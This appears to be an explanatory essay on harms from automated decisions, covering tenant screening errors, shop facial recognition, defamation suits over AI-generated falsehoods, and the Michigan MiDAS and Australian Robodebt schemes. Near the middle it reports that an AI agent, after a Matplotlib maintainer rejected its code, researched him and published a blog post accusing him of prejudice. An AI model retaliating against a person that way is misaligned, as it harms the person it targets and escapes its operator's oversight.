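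The alert had no effect on RentGrow's recommendation, which came from the criminal records. The property manager testified that she read past the first page only when the recommendation was something other than "accept", and that she was not sure what OFAC was. Fernandez argued that sending the report was itself an injury. A trial judge agreed, and said a jury could conclude that the manager had seen the alert and forgotten it. Rushing, writing for the appeals court, held that a reputation suffers only if someone reads the accusation and understands it. Rushing relied on a footnote in *TransUnion* that calls for evidence that a document was "actually read and not merely processed".

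This seems right for Fernandez's alert, because the alert did not change how the landlord treated him. But the test works badly when software makes the decision. RentGrow already applied the landlord's criteria to produce its recommendation, and a landlord could easily automate the refusals too. An applicant would then lose the flat even though nobody had read the false criminal records. Her reputation would be intact if reputation is a shared perception, but it makes more sense to say that the label harmed it, since the landlord used the label to decide how to treat her.

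She could probably still sue over the lost flat, because that is a tangible injury whatever happened to her reputation. Smaller losses are harder to bring to court. Katell gives the example of a caller who is rude to a service representative and may have to wait longer on future calls. If software alone sets the waiting time, it's possible that no person ever thinks badly of the caller, and she has little chance of discovering the label or proving the harm it caused.

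The reading test also makes class actions harder. RentGrow argued that a court would have to find out whether a leasing agent had read and understood the alert in each person's report. The appeals court set aside the approval of the class action and sent the case back for reconsideration. The Act allows statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 per person, as well as punitive damages and legal fees, but many people would probably not sue alone over an alert they can't prove anyone read.

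### How often are the reports wrong?

The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 study of US credit reports was for years the standard reference on errors. About one in five of its 1,001 participants got at least one of their three reports corrected after a dispute, and about one in twenty had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan. Those figures are 14 years old and a poor guide to current reports.

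More recent evidence shows worse errors in criminal background checks. In *The problem with criminal records* (2023), Stewart and Sarah Lageson of Rutgers University examined official New Jersey records for 101 people, which the state links to individuals by fingerprint. They compared these records with background checks from a federally regulated company and results from an unregulated data provider of the kind behind "people search" websites. The regulated checks wrongly attributed at least one charge to 60 percent of participants, and the unregulated ones did so to 50 percent. About 90 percent of participants had at least one real charge missing.

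These percentages count people with at least one error, so most entries could still have been correct. All the participants had criminal records, and people who have never had contact with the police may face a lower risk. With 101 participants, the true figure for the regulated checks could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent, and even 50 percent is high for a product that employers use to decide whom to hire. That uncertainty also makes the study weak evidence that regulated companies do worse than unregulated ones.

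Stewart blames much of the problem on matching by names, aliases and birth dates instead of fingerprints. Tenant reports can go wrong in the same way. The National Consumer Law Center's guide *FCRA Remedies When Criminal Records Lead to Rental Denials* lists reports about the wrong person among the common errors, often caused by unsophisticated or overly broad matching criteria.

Vendors have a reason to match names loosely. A landlord who unknowingly rents to someone on the OFAC list could break the law and may blame the vendor for missing the name. If a loose match instead leads the landlord to reject a Fernandez who isn't on the list, the landlord can usually find another tenant. Loose matching therefore mainly harms the applicant, as do hiring screens that reject suitable people at little loss to the employer.

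### False accusations in shops

Some British shops use facial recognition to check customers against watchlists. Warren Rajah was shopping at a Sainsbury's in south London when three staff members approached him, one of them comparing his face with a picture on a phone. They took his shopping and told him to leave without explaining why. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), the system had flagged somebody else and the staff had picked out the wrong man. Rajah had to send his passport and a photograph to Facewatch, the company that supplies the system, to establish that he was not on the watchlist. Sainsbury's apologized and offered him a £75 voucher.

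In April 2025, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods three weeks earlier. On that visit he had bought a £7 packet of cat treats, and the shop's video confirmed that he had paid. He refused a £25 voucher. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to the UK's data protection regulator on his behalf.

Facewatch attributed both incidents to human error, which may be right in a narrow sense. The alert in Rajah's case was about another person, and the accusation against Long would have been false even if the camera had recognized him perfectly. A test of how well the software compares faces could therefore miss both mistakes. But neither man would have faced the same accusation without the system, which gave staff a reason to confront a stranger and, in Long's case, carried a false allegation over to his next visit. Correction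 can also be slow. WinFuture's *Ladendiebstahl* (2026) reports that innocent British shoppers have trouble getting off the lists.

Software that rarely mistakes one face for another can still produce many false accusations. Suppose a supermarket chain scans shoppers on 10 million visits a year. The software wrongly matches one in 10,000 visitors who aren't on the watchlist and recognizes 90 percent of those who are. The table uses these invented numbers to show what happens when listed people are fairly rare and when they are very rare.

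| | One visit in 5,000 is by a listed person | One visit in 50,000 is by a listed person |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by listed people | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 1,800 | 180 |
| False alerts (rounded) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 36% | 85% |

The software is equally good in both columns. False alerts stay at about 1,000 because nearly all visitors are innocent, while the number of correct alerts depends on how many listed people come in. A guard who has heard that the system is wrong only once in 10,000 scans may assume that an alert is almost certainly right, but in the second column most alerts are wrong. Nearly all name-only matches to the OFAC list will be false for the same reason, since very few people who apply for a flat are terrorists or drug traffickers.

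Doubling the length of the watchlist also roughly doubles the number of false alerts. Suppose the chance of a false match between two particular strangers is one in 100 million. If the software compares each shopper with 10,000 listed people, the chance of a false alert rises to about one in 10,000 per visit, as in the table.

Some shoppers would get more of those alerts than others. At the average rate, someone who shops twice a week, or about 100 times a year, has roughly a 1 percent chance of a false alert in a year. But a person who closely resembles someone on the list may trigger one on almost every visit, in every branch that uses the list. Staff who check the alerts can catch many of the false ones if they take longer over the comparison than they did with Rajah.

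### When the police act on a match

Stan (2026), in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*, reported in July that Facewatch planned to notify the police about four seconds after a flagged person entered a shop. Civil liberties groups called this a "dangerous escalation". Under the plan, someone in Long's position could have to explain himself to a police officer as well as a shop assistant, and the quick alert would leave little time to check whether the original allegation was true.

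In the United States, false facial recognition matches at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid led to a Federal Trade Commission order. US police also use facial recognition to search for suspects after a crime, by comparing an image from a security camera with a large collection of photographs. If one innocent person in a million looks similar enough to count as a match, a search of 10 million photographs will produce about ten innocent candidates, whether or not the offender is in the collection.

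Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020, after a facial recognition search linked his old driving license photo to video of a man stealing watches. They held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors dropped the case about two weeks later. In 2024, Detroit settled his lawsuit by agreeing to pay him $300,000 and to stop its officers from arresting people based only on a facial recognition match.

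## Who is liable when a machine makes a false statement about someone?

Robert Williams could sue Detroit because its police had arrested him. Someone whose reputation is all that was harmed usually has to sue for defamation, which judges developed for people who say or print damaging things about each other. The rules vary by country and US state, but an American plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about her, that it reached a third person, that the defendant was at fault, and that it harmed her.

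Fault is the hardest of these to apply to software. An editor who prints a false story either believed it, doubted it or didn't check it. Software has no beliefs, so a court has to look for fault in the people who built or ran it, who may never have seen the sentence. How much fault the plaintiff must prove depends on who she is. A private person normally needs to show only negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A public figure must show "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, whether or not there was any spite.

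### Can a score be false?

American judges tend to treat ratings like Mary Louis's SafeRent score as opinions, which nobody can prove true or false. In 2007, a federal judge dismissed a suit by Seattle lawyers against Avvo, a website that rated lawyers out of ten. Avvo's formula reflected its own view of what matters in a lawyer, and the judge thought no reasonable reader would take the result for a fact. On this view, a rating is an opinion even when a computer calculates it from public records.

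Some scores come with a claim that people can check. If a vendor tells landlords that 30 percent of applicants with a certain score fall behind on the rent, and the real figure is 12 percent, the vendor has made a false statement. But that statement is about a group, and defamation requires a false statement about the plaintiff herself.

A person harmed by a low score may do better to challenge the facts behind it than the score itself. The US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that calling a statement an opinion does not protect a speaker who implies a false fact. Suppose a credit bureau wrongly lists a bankruptcy in a woman's file, and her score falls from 720 to 580. A lender who sees only the 580 will assume she has had serious money trouble. Whether the number implies a false fact is debatable, but it would be strange to hold the bureau liable for reporting the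 bankruptcy and not for reporting the resulting score.

Even when a report contains a factual error, such as somebody else's conviction, the vendor may have a defense called qualified privilege. It protects people who pass on information in good faith to someone with a legitimate interest in it, as a former employer does in a reference. A landlord has that kind of interest in an applicant's record. Vendors lose the privilege if they act with malice or share the report more widely than necessary, but in many states they keep it if they make an honest, careless mistake.

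The Fair Credit Reporting Act bars many of the remaining claims. Someone who learns what is in her file through disclosures the Act requires generally cannot use that information to sue the bureau, the businesses that supplied it or the lender that relied on it for defamation, negligence or invasion of privacy. The exception is false information supplied with malice or intent to injure her. She can still sue under the Act itself, as Ramirez did in *TransUnion*, where the Court used defamation only as a comparison to decide who had suffered an injury.

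The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports on individuals, so a business has to sue for defamation instead. Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont contractor, sued the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet for telling five subscribers that Greenmoss had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old whom the bureau paid to read court filings had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy for the company's. A jury awarded Greenmoss $350,000, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in 1985. If software had made the same mistake, Greenmoss would have had to show that whoever chose the matching rule was at fault.

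### Three rulings on generated text

Generated text can look much more like ordinary defamation when it accuses a named person of a specific crime in full sentences. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the summary falsely described the suit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. The summary also identified him as the foundation's chief financial officer, a post he had never held. Walters sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

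Robby Starbuck, an activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI products produced in August, September and October 2025. They included claims that he had been accused of raping a minor and had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. Judge Meghan Adams let the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, go ahead on 24 July 2026. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar statements. They settled, and he agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations, which are falsehoods that AI systems make up.

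The plaintiffs in Munich were two related publishing companies. When someone typed the name of their online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Accepting the suggestion brought up an AI Overview, a search summary written by Google's AI. It began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, bills for services based on phone calls that never happened, and frequent changes of name. Its first listed source was a law firm's warning about a different business. LG München I (2026), a regional court, ordered Google on 28 May to stop making most of these claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

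| | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google | The Munich publishers v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff wanted | Damages | Damages | An order to stop |
| Stage | After both sides had gathered evidence | Before any evidence | Interim order after a hearing |
| Fault required | At least negligence | Actual malice | None |
| Result | OpenAI won | The case continues | Google lost on most points |
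| Afterwards | No appeal reported by mid-November 2026 | Evidence-gathering | Google said it would appeal |

The two American rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Judge Adams had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and decide only whether he could conceivably win, and Google assumed for the sake of its motion that AI output can be defamatory. Walters lost after he had been given the chance to gather evidence and had very little to present.

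### Did anyone take it as fact?

Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that he sat on the foundation's board, knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen its warnings. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. The Georgia court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" without checking it.

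Delaware law may be more favorable to plaintiffs. Adams noted that it does not require a reader to have believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it was damaging.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges in its complaint that a Google AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it over its sales practices. Its customers seem to have believed the statement. One canceled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even though the company's chief executive had told them the claim was false. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, whereas Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes Wolf River's case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company has evidence of lost business and does not appear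 to be a public figure.

No court has yet tested that evidence. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes, found no report of a ruling on the merits by 15 November.

Companies argue that their disclaimers should protect them from liability. In January 2026, Mealey's *Google* (2026) reported Google's argument in another case that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews convey facts. If courts accept this, hardly anyone could win a suit over generated text. The judge in that case treated it as disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. Adams also postponed the issue because she had no evidence of which warnings Google's users saw.

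The Munich court also rejected the related argument that users know they should check an overview against its links. It compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The court found no hint in the overview that it might be unreliable, and pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

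A disclaimer also relies on people other than the plaintiff to act on it. It helps Wolf River only if the company's customers heed the warning, and they may have little reason to, because choosing another solar installer is easier than investigating a lawsuit.

Plaintiffs often cannot find out who read the statement. Unlike a newspaper article, a chatbot's answer is written for one user, and only the company might have a record of it. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had, by its own account, given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he was asking the court to trust software that he had accused of constantly lying about him. Adams allowed the allegation because it was at least possible. The figure is probably fictitious, since a chatbot does not normally have access to other people's conversations. Starbuck also described two people who had approached him about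 what they had read, but he may have to identify them before he can prove much.

### Whose knowledge counts?

A public figure who sues a company must prove that the particular people responsible for the statement knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was true. Showing that the company in general bore the person ill will isn't enough. At a newspaper, the people responsible are usually the reporter and the editor. Nobody at Google chose the words about Starbuck, so it is unclear who their equivalents are. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025, shortly before the 22 statements appeared. Adams refused to assume that Google's lawyers were the wrong people to tell, because running an AI product is "certainly a team effort".

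Starbuck also alleged that Google's AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives disliked. Without evidence, Adams was unwilling to rule out that the software could examine its own design and report on it accurately. It seems very unlikely that it could. A language model can make up a confession as easily as a criminal record, so the letters are much better evidence.

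Walters had no such letters, and argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would hallucinate. The Georgia court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. The court relied on OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. Walters did not try to rebut the expert. Eric Goldman's blog points out that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it.

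The court's answer has some force, since every newspaper also knows that it will print mistakes. But someone at a newspaper normally reads a story before it appears, and nobody at OpenAI reads ChatGPT's answers first. If a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day about named people, and one in a million contains an invented crime, ten people a day face a false accusation. Under the Georgia court's reasoning, those people must bear the harm themselves if the company has taken as much care as its competitors.

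A complaint can change this, because someone at the company then knows about the error. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over AI Overviews that described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that he complained in May 2025 and got a private apology. In June 2026, according to his amended complaint, an overview still described him as serving a life sentence. Like Starbuck, he must prove actual malice, and an error that continued for a year after an apology looks more like recklessness than an unreported error does.

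Notice of one false statement is weaker evidence that a company knew about the next, though. Keene says that in September 2026 an overview called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", which he also says is false. In his 2025 complaints he had told Google that he was not a murderer, but he may not have mentioned drugs. A model can keep producing new false statements about the same person, whereas a printed libel stays the same until someone withdraws it. If each new statement needs its own complaint, the person has to keep watching for them, possibly for years.

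It's also unclear what a company should do once it knows its model is making a false statement about someone. Google objected that Starbuck had not explained how the company could have fixed the problem. OpenAI faced the same question in 2023, when ChatGPT said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison over a bribery scandal he had exposed. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error, though he never sued. By late 2024, users had noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write his name. That prevents the false statement, but it also blocks true statements about him and about anyone else called Brian Hood.

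German law avoids much of this difficulty by separating an order to stop from an award of damages. The Munich publishers did not have to show that anyone at Google was at fault, only that Google had caused the harm. Google had already replaced the disputed overview, and a later version included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company. The court issued the order anyway, because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again. The order protects the publishers in future but does not compensate them for any customers they have already lost.

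### Is the output the company's own speech?

US law gives companies a further defense if the words came from somebody else. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another party provided. If a forum post falsely accuses a plumber of fraud, he can sue the person who wrote it, but not the forum or the search engine that led people to it. The immunity does not cover content that the service helped to create or develop.

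Companies can argue that a language model only rearranges what other people have written. Google told The Decoder that its overviews "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). American courts have protected some automated suggestions. In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), Google's software suggested advertising phrases to companies that were allegedly defrauding phone users. The judge considered the software a neutral tool and held that Google was immune.

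Law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. This seems right for an invented accusation. No other party had provided the claim that Walters embezzled money, so he had nobody else to sue. An overview that accurately quotes the forum post about the plumber has a better claim to immunity. Cases in between are harder, such as an overview that combines true reports about two plumbers with the same name into a false one about a single person. Adams's ruling does not help with these cases, because Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion.

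In a case of this kind, the Munich court held that the overview was Google's own statement. The overview had its own wording and structure, and it linked the publishers to dubious companies that none of its sources connected with them. Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced it. The court therefore refused Google the protection that EU law gives to companies that merely host other people's content. It added that granting this protection would have left a gap in the publishers' own protection, since the websites the overview drew on had not made the false claims.

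Treating output as the company's own speech could also make companies too cautious. The easiest way to avoid liability is to stop the software from discussing living people, but voters would have trouble using it to check a politician's criminal convictions. The court replied that Google had not shown that liability would make AI in search impossible, and that people can navigate the web without overviews. This reasoning is more convincing for search than for chatbots, which have no list of links for people to use instead.

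Although Google faced a speaker's liability, the court gave the overview little weight as free expression, because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express anybody's conviction. The court also required Google to prove that seriously damaging factual claims were true, and found anonymous customer reviews insufficient. But Google won on the statement that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because the court did not consider it damaging enough to shift the burden of proof and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

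Connor, writing for the German broadcaster DW, reported that the ruling was not yet final.

### When an AI agent attacks someone

OpenAI and Google were easy to identify, but the person behind an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, may not be. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for such contributions. The agent then researched his history and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of protecting his territory out of insecurity. It later posted an apology. An anonymous person eventually claimed to have set up the agent but denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared.

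Shambaugh could not sue the agent, because it is not a legal person and has no money of its own. But Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions a plan by Delaware officials to give legal personhood to firms that run autonomously. A plaintiff could then sue such a firm, but might still collect nothing unless the law also required it to hold money or insurance.

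The person who set up the agent is the most obvious defendant. They let it publish unsupervised, which a court could well consider careless, and it makes little sense for someone to escape liability by not reading what their own software posts. The company whose language model the agent used had no warning about Shambaugh and did not choose to publish anything, so he would probably have a weaker case against it than Walters had against OpenAI. The service that hosted the blog could rely on Section 230, since the post came from its user's software, not its own.

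Even against the right defendant, Shambaugh would have trouble winning. "Insecure" and "prejudiced" are mostly opinions, and the post disclosed the rejection they were based on. He would need to find a false statement of fact in the post and show that it harmed him. He has worried publicly that a future employer's AI might find the post and count it against him, but that harm would be hard to prove if the employer never told him why it didn't hire him. He would also have to identify the operator, probably by asking a court to order the hosting service to hand over its records, which might lead only to a throwaway email address.

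## What is lost when a decision cannot be understood or contested?

Scott Shambaugh could at least read what the agent had published about him and reply to it. People whom software accuses of fraud or turns down for a job often cannot do even that, because nobody tells them what the decision rests on. They lack due process, or fair procedure, which has five main parts:

- Notice: the person learns of the decision in time to do something about it.
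- Reasons: she learns which facts and which rule led to it.
- A chance to answer: she can give her side and produce evidence, ideally before the decision takes effect.
- An impartial decider: whoever hears her has no stake in the outcome and has the power to change it.
- Correction: if she is right, somebody reverses the decision, repays what she lost and fixes the record.

Each part is of little use without the others. A woman who gets a letter accusing her of benefit fraud has had notice, but if the letter contains no reasons, she has to guess what to deny. Even if she guesses correctly, her reply only helps if someone reads it.

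The US Constitution guarantees due process against the government but generally not against companies, so someone in Mary Louis's position needs a statute that gives her a right to know the reasons for a decision. Two of the best-documented failures, in Michigan and Australia, involve governments, possibly because lawsuits and public inquiries forced officials to disclose records.

### How silence became fraud in Michigan

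In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to look for people who had claimed unemployment benefits dishonestly. It compared their claims with the wages that employers had reported. A mismatch can be innocent, for example if an employer enters a payment in the wrong week. But the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020) describes how the agency's rules could turn a mismatch into a finding of deliberate fraud without any employee looking at it:

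1. The software flagged the mismatch and sent the person a questionnaire.
2. If she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, it recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency.
3. If she did reply, certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she had also indicated that she did not mean to give false information.
4. The software sent notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
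5. If she did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, it began intercepting her tax refunds. The agency could then take part of her wages.

Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS could not establish what anyone intended. Failure to answer a questionnaire was especially weak evidence because the software reviewed claims going back six years. According to another ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used, and others were never sent. People who did receive one could not see why the agency suspected them.

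Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. In May 2014, the agency opened a fraud case against her and posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she did not answer. A year later it demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, so she was partly to blame for missing the questionnaire, but deleting them was not evidence that she had lied about a job.

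Appealing on time didn't always stop the agency from collecting. In December 2014 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910, and he appealed before the deadline. As the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts, the state's hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. In September the agency reviewed the information he had submitted and concluded that he had been entitled to the benefits. It later returned his money.

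The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that about 40,000 workers were affected. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018 that the state reviewed its fraud findings from this period and reversed about 85 percent of those the software had made alone. The 93 percent figure in Courthouse News's coverage of Cahoo's lawsuit comes from an earlier, smaller review.

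Bauserman and others sued the state in 2015. Seven years later, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can claim damages when the state violates their right to due process and no other adequate remedy exists. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that a court approved the settlement in January 2024 and that about 3,000 people were to share it. That is roughly $6,700 each before legal fees.

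Most of the 40,000 could not take part. An earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). The ruling applied a six-month deadline that began when the state first took someone's property. A person who did not understand why her tax refund was missing could therefore lose her claim before she knew she had one. The state did refund money to some people outside the settlement.

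### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australian benefits for students and unemployed people depend on what they earn each fortnight. The tax office's records often gave only a yearly total. From July 2015 to November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government divided these totals evenly across the fortnights and compared the averages with what people had reported at the time. It asked them to explain any difference. If they could not, it treated the average as their real income and billed them for the supposed overpayments.

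Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. (These rates are invented, and all amounts are in Australian dollars.) Her $26,000 in wages averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year.

| Each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumed |
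|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe $5,850, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

Irregular earnings like hers are normal for people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who analyzed government data for the public inquiry into the scheme, wrote on the website Austaxpolicy that at most 10 percent of recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. Among those on youth payments, less than 3 percent did.

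Deanna Amato earned $24,811 at a café in the 2011–12 tax year and received a student benefit from April 2012. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), averaging her café earnings over the whole year gave her an income of $949.05 a fortnight, and in February 2018 a compliance officer concluded that she owed $2,924.28. The government added a penalty of about 10 percent and sent its letters to an address she had left in 2014. In September 2018 it took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87, and she found out the following January from her accountant.

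When Amato phoned to ask about the debt, a staff member checked the calculation, found a wrong start date and lowered the debt to $2,504.42, but still used the average. She sued in June 2019. The department then asked her former employer and her bank for records, and had both two weeks later. Its new calculation showed that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $482.83 in another.

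The government returned her money in August, almost a year after taking it, and agreed to pay $92 in interest, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her. In November it consented to court orders declaring the debt invalid. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* quotes the judge's conclusion that "no probative material" supported the assumption that her earnings were even.

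Across the scheme, the government claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) notes that by the end of May 2017, a tribunal that reviews government decisions had rejected averaging about 29 times. The government kept using the method but did not appeal, so the question did not reach a court until people like Amato sued.

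The government promised to refund what it had collected, and in 2021 it settled a class action for $112 million, mainly to compensate people for the time they had gone without their money. The judge who approved the settlement saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, then made public thousands of documents, including a 2014 warning from government lawyers that averaging might not be lawful. Two class members asked to reopen the case.

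In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to another $475 million in compensation. The Federal Court of Australia approved the deal in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). People who paid money toward a debt based wholly on averaging can take $1,750 without further proof, or apply for more if they can document their losses. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports about 125,000 registered claimants. If the administrator pays out the full sum, they will receive about $3,500 each on average after the litigation funder takes its $35 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individually assessed payments will probably start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

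### Is anyone harmed when the result is right?

Amato and Bauserman suffered both a wrong result and an unfair procedure. To see whether the procedure matters by itself, suppose two women have each received $1,000 too much in benefits. One gets a letter with the figures, has a month to dispute them, and then repays the money. The other finds $1,000 missing from her tax refund and can't get anyone to tell her why. Both have repaid what they owed, but the second woman had no chance to plan for the loss, doesn't know whether it will happen again, and may spend days trying to find out what it was for.

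American law recognizes the denial of a proper hearing as a harm in itself but awards little money for it. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), schools had suspended two students without a proper hearing. The Supreme Court held that if the suspensions were justified, the students could recover no more than one dollar unless they proved that the lack of a hearing had itself caused them distress.

The second Robodebt settlement follows a similar approach. The government first gave some people a debt based on averaging, then recalculated it properly and found that they owed at least as much as it had collected. They can get $1,000 only if they show that the original debt caused them some loss. People who answered the first letter with their real earnings, and whose debts came from those earnings, get nothing. Excluding them seems defensible, since they had notice and a chance to answer, and their debts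 were based on evidence. But some of them had to hunt for old payslips because of a calculation that made no sense.

Results are also often only partly right. Kristen Mendyk, who sued alongside Cahoo, conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. If so, the state was right to ask for the $9,355 it had overpaid and wrong to add $22,702 in penalties. She later admitted fraud, but the admission is weak evidence of her intent because it was part of a settlement that cut her bill to $6,793.70. A fair hearing might have settled the question. The missing procedure is a real but probably small harm when everyone already knows that the result is right, but more often nobody can know that without the procedure.

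### How much procedure is worth its cost?

Giving everyone a full hearing before every decision would be very expensive. US courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his file, and he argued that he was owed a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong and how much extra safeguards would help, and what those safeguards would cost the government.

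The Court ruled against Eldridge. It thought his payments could stop before he had a hearing, partly because the decision to stop them rested mainly on medical reports and he had been able to respond in writing. It had reached the opposite result for welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on.

To apply the test to an automated benefit cut, suppose software cuts off 10,000 people who each receive $800 a month. Having staff review each case first would cost $60 per case, or $600,000 in total, and would catch three quarters of the mistakes. Without a review, a wrong cut takes five months to reverse, so the person goes without $4,000. If 20 percent of the cuts are wrong, the reviews spare 1,500 people a combined $6 million in missed income. If 1 percent are wrong, they spare 75 people $300,000, which is half what the reviews cost.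 Even then, the agency might owe people a review, because someone who waits five months for the money may be evicted in the meantime.

An agency that does not check its software's decisions does not know whether its error rate is 1 percent or 20 percent. It may look at how many people appeal, but a low number could mean either that the software is accurate or that people never saw the letters notifying them of the decisions.

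Some safeguards cost almost nothing. Michigan's older fraud questionnaire warned people that not replying would lead to a finding of fraud, but the MiDAS version omitted the warning. A consulting firm had recommended that the agency state clearly that the form concerned fraud and list the possible penalties. Adding a few sentences to a form easily passes the *Mathews* test when the person could owe thousands of dollars. In its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the federal court in Michigan held that the forms did not adequately inform people of the accusation, but it left open how much difference this had made to most of the plaintiffs.

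### When the mistake is in the rule

Hearings work best for correcting factual mistakes about one person. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argued that automation creates a different problem, because it merges two steps that American law normally separates: making a rule and applying it. An agency usually has to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before adopting it, and has to hear the person concerned when applying it. A programmer who translates a policy into code can accidentally change its meaning, and the software then applies the changed rule to everybody. The public has had no chance to comment on the change, because officially the rule is still the same. By Citron's account, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits software.

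Robodebt fits this argument, except that officials chose averaging deliberately. The inquiry found that the proposal put to the cabinet falsely described how income was assessed as unchanged. Each successful appeal to the tribunal removed one debt, but the government kept using averaging for everyone else. If 400,000 people receive bills under a bad rule and 1 percent appeal and win, 396,000 bills remain.

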